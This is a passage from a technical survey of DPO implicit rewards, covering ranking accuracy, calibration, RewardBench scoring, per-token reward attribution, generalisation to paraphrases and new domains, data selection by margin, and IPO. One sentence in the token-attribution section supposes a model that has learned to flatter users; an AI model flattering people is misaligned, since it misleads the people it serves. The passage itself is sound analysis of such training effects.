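Some models are available only through a service that returns text, or log-probabilities for a few likely tokens. An evaluator can't compute the implicit reward of an arbitrary response from that output. The calculation also needs the response's log-probability under the reference policy, so access to the policy alone isn't enough.

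### Implicit reward accuracy and likelihood ranking

Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Under likelihood ranking, the policy is correct on a pair if it gives the chosen response the higher probability. If raters chose A in the example above, the policy ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by likelihood.

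Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the second measure in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They considered it more important in practice because users receive responses sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of two policies. They tested four open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Two of the models were trained with DPO (Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B), and two were other preference-tuned chat models (Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B). On most datasets, the models ranked the responses correctly less than 60% of the time.

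On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, they also estimated how many pairs an ideal, perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. They used the relation from the previous section between the ideal policy and the reference policy, replacing the reward difference with the log-odds of the raters' preferences. The four models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly, while the median estimates for an ideal policy, taken over a range of β values, were 93–99%. With log-probabilities averaged over tokens, the models reached 53–54% and the ideal medians were 73–98%.

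Length probably explains much of why a result falls below the 50% expected from guessing. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and every additional token lowers a response's total probability. The implicit reward largely avoids this problem because the reference policy also gives long responses low probabilities, and subtraction removes the part that the two models share.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. When all raters agreed, the log-odds would be infinite, so Chen and colleagues replaced a share of 100% with a slightly lower value. Agreement among a few raters is weak evidence of such a strong preference, and treating it as strong evidence raises the ideal accuracy. Yang and colleagues' estimate in the previous section implies an ideal accuracy of only about 54%, but it is for a different model and uses reward scores whose scale is doubtful. Neither figure is a dependable upper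 limit for DPO in general.

Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with GPT-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Llama 2 7B, three times each, and followed 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily and margins grew, but mostly on pairs that were already in the right order. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model ranked correctly fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

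They explain this with an exact condition. Let c be the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the example with A as the chosen response, c is 34, so the margin has to reach 3.4 and the loss has to fall to 0.033. At the actual margin of 0.4, the loss has fallen from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.51, but the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

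Chen and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the DPO objective. But a margin of 3.4 corresponds to 97% of raters preferring A. If fewer do, the best RLHF policy also leaves B more probable than A, for the reason given in the previous section.

Likelihood ranking was also an imperfect guide to the quality of a model's writing. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 responses at different stages of training the Pythia model and had GPT-4 judge them. At first, the win rate rose with ranking accuracy. As the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that increasing margins too much damages general writing ability, though they tested this with only one preference dataset.

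They proposed using better reference policies and making preference pairs from the current policy's own responses. Later work on the same problem includes Yang and colleagues' CPO and the online DPO stage of Ministral 3. Papers still use different measures. Gopalan and colleagues reported likelihood rankings for AuxDPO on RewardBench 2, so their figures aren't comparable with implicit reward accuracies on the same benchmark.

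### Accuracy, margin size and calibration

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Suppose three models rank 75 out of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and each model's margins all have the same size, positive for the correct pairs and negative for the others:

| Size of every margin | Accuracy | Mean margin | Modelled confidence | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.05 | 52% | 0.67 |
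| 1.1 | 75% | 0.55 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 75% | 2.00 | 98% | 1.02 |

The third model has the largest mean margin but the highest loss, because it is almost certain about every pair, including the 25 it gets wrong. Developers often watch the mean margin during training. It shows whether the policy is moving toward the labels, but not whether the labels are right or whether the policy has become too confident. A few pairs with very large margins can also raise the mean while most pairs' margins don't change.

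Calibration measures how closely modelled probabilities match raters' choices. The second model is calibrated because it gives its favoured response a 75% chance and is right 75% of the time. To test a real model, an evaluator groups held-out pairs by modelled confidence and checks how often raters chose the favoured response in each group. This works with one label per pair if each group has enough pairs. The test requires the correct β, and a mistake in the reference checkpoint will distort the result.

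Good calibration isn't enough on its own. If every implicit reward is zero, the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. That prediction is perfectly calibrated when the pairs are in random order, but useless for choosing between responses. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both calibration and accuracy, or use the average loss on held-out pairs, which depends on both.

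The highest accuracy one can expect also depends on the test data. Lambert and colleagues report that well-known sets of human preferences have accuracy ceilings of 60–70% because raters disagree. A score of 65% on such a set may be close to the maximum, while the same score on pairs of correct and faulty programs would be poor.

Scale matters more if someone uses the implicit reward to train another policy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its accuracy unchanged but changes the policy that optimising it produces. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

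They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can certify that a developer has removed a bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction, test data and test scores, but different reference policies. When a policy optimises the corrected reward, the true reward rises in two cases and falls in the other two. The result also holds for corrections applied directly to a DPO implicit reward, provided the score does not depend on the constant for each prompt, as is true of accuracy.

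An experiment with an explicit reward model shows how this can happen. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. An evaluator could detect such a change only by examining responses from the new policy.

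### How RewardBench scores DPO models

RewardBench made implicit reward accuracy a standard measurement. Its main part has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many pairs have a checkable reason for the label. In the programming pairs, for example, the chosen response is correct code and the rejected one contains a bug. A fifth category uses test data from older preference datasets and has half the weight of each of the others in the final score.

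For a DPO model, the benchmark computes the log-ratio of each response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference policy, and counts a win if the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. Random guessing scores 50%. Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 reward models, including DPO models, but could score a DPO model this way only when its reference model was available.

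They also scored ten DPO models without their reference models, and accuracy fell clearly, as expected from the worked example. Without the reference policy, the score also reflects how common a response's wording is and how long the response is, which have little to do with what the model learned from the preference pairs. An evaluator who lacks the reference model should report the result as a likelihood score, not as implicit reward accuracy.

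*RM-Bench* (2024) also included DPO models when it tested whether nearly 40 reward models respond to the substance of an answer or to its style. Such benchmark scores don't necessarily predict how useful a reward is in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of policies trained with those reward models.

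*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, with new prompts written by people. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the paper reports that its scores correlate strongly with performance in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets, and all subsets except the one for ties pair one chosen response with three rejected ones.

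The change of format probably explains part of the drop. Random guessing now scores 25%, and a reward that ranks the chosen response above each rejected one 90% of the time, independently, would rank it above all three only 73% of the time. It is unclear whether RewardBench 2's own leaderboard still scores DPO models by their implicit rewards. The format allows this, since an evaluator can compute a log-ratio for each of the four responses to a prompt and check whether the chosen response has the highest.

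### Dividing the reward between tokens

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is the implicit reward. The share of token t is

r̂_t = β [log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)].

An evaluator can colour each token by this value to see which parts of a response training favoured. If a model has learned to flatter, the words "What a brilliant question" might have high positive values. The values still add up to the same total for the response, but the way that total is divided between tokens is less meaningful than it looks.

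One reason is that different divisions can represent the same preferences. Suppose three tokens have rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Moving 0.5 from the first to the second gives −0.2, 0.6 and −0.2, which still total 0.2. Potential-based shaping generalises this by assigning a number to every partial response and adding the change in that number to each token's reward. As Lamparth and colleagues explain, the added amounts cancel over a complete response, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. Preference labels apply to whole responses, so they can't determine which division is right.

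In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) accept this limitation and use the log-ratio division as a convention, which at least gives the same answer for the same two models. They tracked the token values through DPO training and found that only 56% of the tokens with the largest values early in training were still among the largest at the end. Which words appear important may therefore depend on when training stopped.

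The values were also less stable where the reference policy was uncertain about the next token. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's implicit reward varied across checkpoints in the second half of training. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference policy's entropy, which measures that uncertainty. A large value may therefore be mostly noise on the opening word of a sentence, where dozens of words are often possible, but is more likely to be meaningful on the last digit of a calculation.

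Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the implicit reward could give disproportionate weight to punctuation and line breaks. They attribute this to measurements taken too early in training, since token rankings gradually approach the final ranking. That argument isn't conclusive, because checkpoints from almost any training run become more similar to the last one as they get closer to it, whether or not the last one identifies the words that mattered to raters.

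The Se-DPO method multiplies each token's implicit reward by a weight inside the DPO loss. A small network computes the weights from the size of the token's reward and the entropy of the reference policy, and updates them throughout training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6% with Se-DPO. Weights computed once, early in training, and then frozen gave only 41.2%. On MT-Bench, Se-DPO scored lower than DPO (6.9 against 8.2).

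The improvement suggests that token values contain some useful information, but it doesn't show whether they agree with human judgements about individual words. Se-DPO also makes the implicit reward harder to extract, because its loss compares weighted sums instead of ordinary log-ratios. An evaluator who wants the quantity that training fitted to the labels needs the weighting network as well as the two language models.

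### When the implicit reward is unbounded

Some analyses treat the implicit reward as a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward that one can modify or optimise. Lamparth and colleagues show that this requires a limit on how far the policy has moved. There must be two positive constants, m and M, such that

m ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ M

for practically every prompt and response that the reference policy can produce. The implicit reward then lies between β log m and β log M. With β at 0.1 and ratios between 1/1,000 and 1,000, for example, it can't go beyond −0.69 or 0.69.

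A policy optimal for a bounded reward always satisfies this condition. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the condition fails only when the policy collapses onto a few responses or drifts to responses outside the reference policy's range. In a collapse, the policy gives almost no probability to answers that the reference policy still produces, and their log-ratios fall towards minus infinity. Averages of the implicit reward may then reflect a few extreme values, and optimising a modified version of the reward may not yield a well-defined policy.

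When each pair has a single label, DPO can push a model in this direction because no minority labels limit the margin. In practice, early stopping and the network's limits keep the ratio finite.

If a language model has a maximum response length, its implicit reward is always bounded, because there are finitely many responses and each has a probability above zero. However, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. If training lowers the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.5, the log-probability of a 2,000-token response falls by 1,000, which gives an implicit reward of −100 at β = 0.1. Evaluators can check for such drops by computing implicit rewards on samples from both the reference policy and the trained policy. Very large negative values on ordinary reference responses are a sign of collapse. Moderate values rule out collapse, but a bounded reward can still rank responses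 wrongly.

### Variants without a reference policy

Some variants of DPO have no reference policy in the loss. The best known is SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy and trains the policy to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a target margin. An evaluator can compute that score from the trained model alone. If A has 100 tokens and B has 60, the scores in the earlier example are proportional to −1.2 and −1.5, so A scores higher even though B is more probable as a whole.

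SimPO's score doesn't separate the effect of preference training from the probabilities the model assigned before it. A fluent cliché may score well because it was common in the pretraining text. The evaluator can still see which responses gained probability by computing the log-ratio between the trained model and the checkpoint from which SimPO started. But SimPO doesn't fit this log-ratio to the labels, so the argument that it recovers the raters' reward doesn't apply. The loss also doesn't limit how far the model moves from the checkpoint, so Lamparth and colleagues see no guarantee that the log-ratio stays bounded.

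Other variants keep the reference policy but change what the log-ratio means. R-DPO, for instance, adds a length penalty of strength α to the DPO loss. At the ideal solution, its policy is optimal for the preference reward minus α times the response's length. The usual calculation returns this penalised reward, so the evaluator has to add α times the length to estimate the preference reward.

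## How well implicit rewards rank unseen responses

An implicit reward can rank all its training pairs correctly and still misrank new responses. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs from the same starting model. In experiments on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward has mostly been less accurate than the explicit one when the wording of the responses or the source of the data changes. The clearest exceptions are in computer code.

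### Accuracy on data from other sources

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, were among the first to make this comparison systematically. They used three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and trained each on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, or the human-labelled Chatbot Arena and Anthropic dialogue data. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. Averaged over the three training sets, the accuracies were as follows:

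| Starting model | Same source, explicit | Same source, implicit | Other sources, explicit | Other sources, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

The implicit and explicit rewards performed almost equally well on data from the same source as the training data, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 points in the worst case.

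High accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source is therefore weak evidence that the implicit reward will be accurate on other data. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on Anthropic's data, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit one on held-out pairs, but 2 points less accurate on the other datasets.

The pattern has exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets, and it averaged 60% on RewardBench, against 56% for the explicit model. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model did better on RewardBench, with 69% against 64% for the implicit reward.

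Datasets from different sources differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of changing each one separately, using Gemma 2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, both labelled by the same group of annotators. For the response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model under both shifts.

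A response shift is hard to avoid in iterative DPO, because the policy generates its own training data. In Lin and colleagues' version, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the response with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. The cycle then repeats. Lin and colleagues started with a Gemma 2B policy whose length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Two rounds with an explicit reward model raised the win rate to 13.86%, while two rounds with the policy's own implicit reward raised it to only 11.13%. They tested a single small model, but the result suggests that a difference of a few points in ranking accuracy can matter once a developer trains on the rankings.

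It is unclear whether the difference would persist in larger models. Outside the training source, it averaged 3.7 points for Gemma 2B and 1.4 for Gemma 7B, which might suggest that it shrinks with size, but it was 3.2 points for Mistral 7B. The later experiments described below used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### How one training pair changes the reward of another response

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the difference. The two rewards can use the same network, data and loss, so the cause must be how each one turns the network's internal state into a number.

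A language model converts the text it has read so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation h(x, y) of the whole prompt and response by a learned vector u and adds up the products:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

Suppose training takes one small gradient step on a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. If the representations stay fixed and only u changes, the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

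η g × h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)],

where η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) is the weight that the loss gives to the pair. The reward of y′ rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. The words in y′ matter only through the representation, so a reworded version of the chosen answer should gain reward too.

The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. To compute these probabilities, a language model keeps one vector for every token in its vocabulary and multiplies it by the representation of the text so far. If only these token vectors change, the same gradient step changes the implicit reward of y′ by approximately

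η g β² × [Σ ρ(k, l) h′(k) · h⁺(l) − Σ ρ(k, l) h′(k) · h⁻(l)].

The first sum runs over every pairing of a position k in y′ with a position l in the chosen response, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The vectors h′(k), h⁺(l) and h⁻(l) represent the text before each position. The coefficient ρ, which has no counterpart in the explicit model, compares the actual tokens at the two positions:

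ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + overlap.

Here p₁ is the probability of the new response's token in the training response's context, and p₂ is the probability of the training response's token in the new response's context. The overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other.

When the tokens are identical, ρ is always positive, and a chosen response raises the reward of other responses that use the same token in similar contexts. ρ can be negative when the tokens differ, especially if each is likely in the other's context, as synonyms often are. Training that makes "yes" more probable has to take probability from alternatives such as "certainly".

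For example, suppose a policy answers a question in one word, with probability 0.4 for "yes" and 0.2 each for "no", "certainly" and "nope". In the training pair "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. The implicit rewards then change in these proportions:

| Response | Effect of the chosen response | Effect of the rejected response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.48 | +0.32 | +0.80 |
| no | −0.32 | −0.88 | −1.20 |
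| certainly | −0.32 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| nope | −0.32 | +0.12 | −0.20 |

"Certainly" means the same as the chosen response, "yes", but its implicit reward falls by exactly as much as that of "nope", so the implicit reward still doesn't distinguish between "certainly" and "nope". An explicit reward model would rank "certainly" above "nope" as long as the representation of "certainly" was closer to that of "yes".

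### New words and new prompts

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both types of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. If the test responses are single tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, however good the representations are. Gradient descent never changes those tokens' vectors, so every test pair stays tied, and a tie counts as half correct. The explicit model also fits the training pairs, but it eventually ranks a test pair correctly whenever the widest-margin boundary between chosen and rejected training representations separates that pair correctly.

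These assumptions rarely hold in practice. Two long answers in English nearly always share many tokens, and DPO normally updates the whole network, including the layers that produce the representations. The theorem shows that the implicit reward can fail completely where an explicit one succeeds, but not how often this happens with real responses.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, reach a more favourable conclusion from nearly the same starting point. They consider prompts such as "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement that does or doesn't fit a personality trait, with "Yes" and "No" as the two responses. In their analysis of single-token responses, the margin of a new pair grows at a rate proportional to

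Σ β² σ(−mᵢ) × sᵢ × [h(x′) · h(xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the training pairs, mᵢ is the current margin of pair i, and h(x′) and h(xᵢ) represent the new prompt and the training prompt. The factor sᵢ compares the responses. It is 2 if the new pair has the same chosen and rejected tokens as the training pair, −2 if they are swapped and 0 if the two pairs have no token in common.

When all the answers are "Yes" or "No", the outcome depends on the prompts' representations. Suppose a model has learned that a cautious persona would agree with "I prefer to play it safe". A new statement about low-risk investments has a similar representation, so its margin moves in the right direction. If the new pair uses other tokens, every sᵢ is zero and so is the margin, as in Razin and colleagues' theorem. The two results are therefore different cases of the same equation.

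Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, DPO ranks all training pairs correctly after a limited number of steps, and they bound the error on new prompts from the same distribution. Developers usually stop DPO after a few passes through the data, so this analysis is closer to practice than theories that assume endless training. Whether the guarantees hold depends on how many separate traits or values the data cover and how similar the responses are in structure. More examples of each trait shorten the training needed to reach a given error bound.

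According to Razin and colleagues, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025) proves that implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts if the training and test responses are the same. This is reassuring for tasks with a fixed set of answers, but evaluators often want to score new free-text responses.

### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Razin and colleagues tested their account by training all the parameters of several models. Their simplest experiment used 120 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no", and always marked agreement as chosen. Four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training and test prompts with both types of reward.

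They then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had reversed the preference, not simply failed to learn about the new words. The choice of paraphrases may have contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response", and two of the four disagreeing training responses begin with "My judgement". Training would have made "My" less probable as an opening word and so lowered the reward of the agreeing paraphrases. This fits Razin and colleagues' explanation, since a word unrelated to the preference would have affected the ranking. But other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result. Razin and colleagues varied the learning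 rate and β, which made little difference, but did not vary the paraphrases.

A more realistic experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses in 200 test pairs, with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translated the originals into French and Spanish. When Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases, they found that 39 had kept the original meaning. They also tested the rewards on mathematics and programming, which they call a domain shift. The average accuracies were:

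| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but the results only partly support the explanation that the implicit reward depends on particular words. Paraphrasing lowered both accuracies by between 6 and 7 points. As expected, this was a larger share of the implicit reward's advantage over random guessing (nearly half) than of the explicit model's (about a quarter). Translation into French replaces almost every word, so it should have hurt the implicit reward most if dependence on particular words were the whole problem. But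 it lowered the implicit accuracy by only 3 points and the explicit accuracy by 10.7.

Razin and colleagues' gap of more than 10 points on the original test pairs also differs from Lin and colleagues' finding that the two types of reward are about equally accurate on data from the same source. Razin and colleagues suggest that new test responses already differ mildly in wording from the training responses, even when they express similar things. The amount of data may also explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples for one or two passes, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 for five passes, until both types of reward ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Neither paper tests this explanation.

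Training on mathematics produced the largest gap. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both types of reward scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8%, while the implicit rewards scored 51.5%, which is close to chance. Testing the implicit rewards only on RewardMATH would have missed this failure.

On general chat, both types scored below 50% after this training, so their similar averages show only that neither had learned anything useful about chat. On code, the implicit reward scored 74.0% and the explicit model 60.4%. The implicit reward had also been better on code after training on UltraFeedback, so this advantage doesn't depend on one training set. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

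Experiments on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model ruled out two other explanations for the gap. An explicit model reads only the representation of the complete response, while the implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished text, which might be misleading. But an explicit model that averaged the representations at all positions behaved much like the ordinary one. The reference policy wasn't the cause either, because a reward that left it out gave similar results.

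Razin and colleagues also trained the same six models to answer whether a response was correct, and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. This reward scored 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit rewards. This suggests that the implicit reward's weakness comes from relying on the probability of the response's own words, rather than simply from using a language model's probabilities.

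In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi and colleagues construct a theoretical case in which an explicit reward model needs fewer comparisons than an implicit one. Razin and colleagues point out that the construction depends on unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two in ordinary training.

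### Whether judging suffers because the policy must also write

Some researchers had proposed a different explanation, the generation–verification gap. In many tasks, such as sudoku, it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. An explicit reward model only has to check responses, while a DPO policy also has to write them. The implicit reward would be harder to train if it could become accurate only when the policy learned to write correct answers.

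Razin and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary. Suppose each prompt has a set of correct responses, and the aim is for every correct response to have an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Multiply the reference policy's probability for each correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The new policy meets the aim exactly, and its total probability of writing a correct response satisfies

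π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) × exp(δ/β).

Suppose the reference policy is correct once in a billion attempts, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. The multiplier is then about 148, so the new policy is correct at most about once in seven million attempts, even though its implicit reward separates all correct responses from all incorrect ones. With a large δ and a small β, the multiplier can be so large that the bound is too loose to be useful. But any positive margin δ, however small, is enough for a correct ranking.

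The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that DPO would find it. To test whether it would, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They created 1,000 training prompts and 200 test prompts. Each prompt described a network of ten points and was paired with one valid route and one invalid route. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with each type of reward.

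The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. But when Razin and colleagues had the same policy write one route for each training and test prompt, none was valid, so the policy had learned to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them.

This is strong evidence that an implicit reward can rank responses well even when its policy generates poor ones, but weaker evidence about the cause of the gap in ordinary text. All the routes consist of the same ten numbers in different orders, so the test responses contained no new tokens and there was little chance of seeing the weakness that Razin and colleagues identify. Razin and colleagues also accept that the generation–verification gap may help to explain why DPO policies often write worse responses than RLHF policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues,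 2025) makes that argument, which concerns the quality of a policy's output, not the accuracy of its implicit reward.

### Selecting training pairs by their implicit margin

An implicit reward that makes mistakes may still contain useful information about preference data. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used implicit rewards to select training pairs. They used an existing Llama 3 policy and its SFT checkpoint to compute the implicit margin of every pair in a dataset, then kept the 10% with the lowest margins. They regard these pairs as the most difficult and therefore the most informative.

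They tested the selection on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs. With each, they trained an explicit reward model from Gemma 2 2B and evaluated it on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Reward model accuracy (lowest-margin 10% / random 10% / all pairs) | DPO win rate (lowest-margin 10% / random 10% / all pairs) |
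|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% / 68.8% / 70.1% | 17.9% / 16.6% / 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% / 71.9% / 78.1% | 20.6% / 19.6% / 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% / 70.2% / 73.9% | 18.4% / 17.5% / 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% / 73.9% / 75.6% | 19.9% / 18.6% / 18.7% |

The selected pairs always outperformed the same number of random pairs. For DPO, they did about as well as the full dataset or better. For reward models, the full dataset usually gave higher overall accuracy. Qi and colleagues state that their selection outperformed the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward model results it did so in only 11 of 20 comparisons, counting each category and each overall score.

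Qi and colleagues' theoretical justification is incomplete. They argue that a small margin produces a large gradient because of the weighting in the DPO loss. But that weighting depends on the margins of the model being trained, which all start at zero, and they compute their margins with a different model.

They also assume that margins are positive, but they sort the pairs by signed value, so the most negative margins come first. If the selecting policy ranks 75% of a dataset's pairs correctly, a quarter of the margins are negative, and the lowest 10%, which the method selects, consists entirely of pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label. The same is true whenever the policy's accuracy is below 90%.

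Where the implicit reward and the labels disagreed, the labels were probably right more often. If the implicit reward had been right in most of those disagreements, most of the selected labels would have been false, and training on them should have worked worse than training on random pairs, but it worked better. The margin was useful for finding pairs that the policy had not learned to rank correctly. In a dataset with many flipped labels, the same rule could collect the mislabelled pairs and discard most of the good ones.

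## What sparse data leaves undetermined

With one label per pair, and often only one pair per prompt, preference data do not determine how large a training pair's margin should be or what implicit reward the model should give to responses that raters never compared.

### Margins without a limit

Suppose four raters label the same pair and three of them prefer the same response. If m is the margin in favour of that response, the average loss is

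−0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m).

When three of four labels prefer the same response, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward margin m of log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% preference. A larger margin would fit the three majority labels slightly better but the dissenting label much worse.

When a pair of responses has only one label, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the implicit reward margin in favour of the preferred response. The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.31 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and it approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite margin minimises it. Extra labels create a finite minimum only if some of them disagree. When 75% of raters prefer one response, four raters are still unanimous about 32% of the time. A single rater picks the less popular response 25% of the time, and the margin then grows without limit in the wrong direction.

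The margin has no upper limit at any β. Lowering β only increases the difference in log-ratios needed to reach a given margin. A margin of 5 requires a difference of 5 at β = 1 and 50 at β = 0.1. In RLHF, the KL penalty can balance a finite reward. With only one label for a pair, however, the reward difference that DPO fits is infinite, so it outweighs any penalty.

In practice, the length of training limits the margin. At a margin of 5, a pair's weight in the gradient is down to 0.007. If each pair had its own parameter, training ten times longer would add only about 2.3 to a margin that was already large. An evaluator who finds a margin of 5 on a training pair might conclude that 99% of raters prefer the chosen response, but the margin mostly reflects the learning rate and the number of steps.

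If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference, so the best policy gives y₂ a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) raised this problem, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) restates the argument in the form given here. In a finite dataset, a pair may look unanimous only because few people labelled it.

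Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

(log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] − 1/(2τ))².

The coefficient τ plays the role of β. Every pair has a finite target because the loss rises again once the difference between the log-ratios exceeds 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training should multiply the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by about 148.

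An evaluator has to interpret IPO margins differently from DPO margins. If a share p of raters prefers one response in a pair and the policy can fit each pair separately, the IPO margin, which is τ times the difference in log-ratios, is p − 0.5. The margin is 0.5 for a unanimous pair and 0.25 for a pair with a 75% majority. The logistic function, which converts DPO margins to preference probabilities, would give the unanimous pair a preference of only 62%.

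Because IPO's target is fixed, adding a preference that agrees with the existing ranking can also shrink the difference between two responses' log-ratios. Suppose the target difference for each compared pair is 5, and raters prefer A to B and B to C. IPO then puts A's log-ratio 10 above C's. If another rater prefers A to C, the difference falls to 6.7, because IPO now pulls that pair towards a difference of 5 as well. Fisch and colleagues prove this for rankings of any length.

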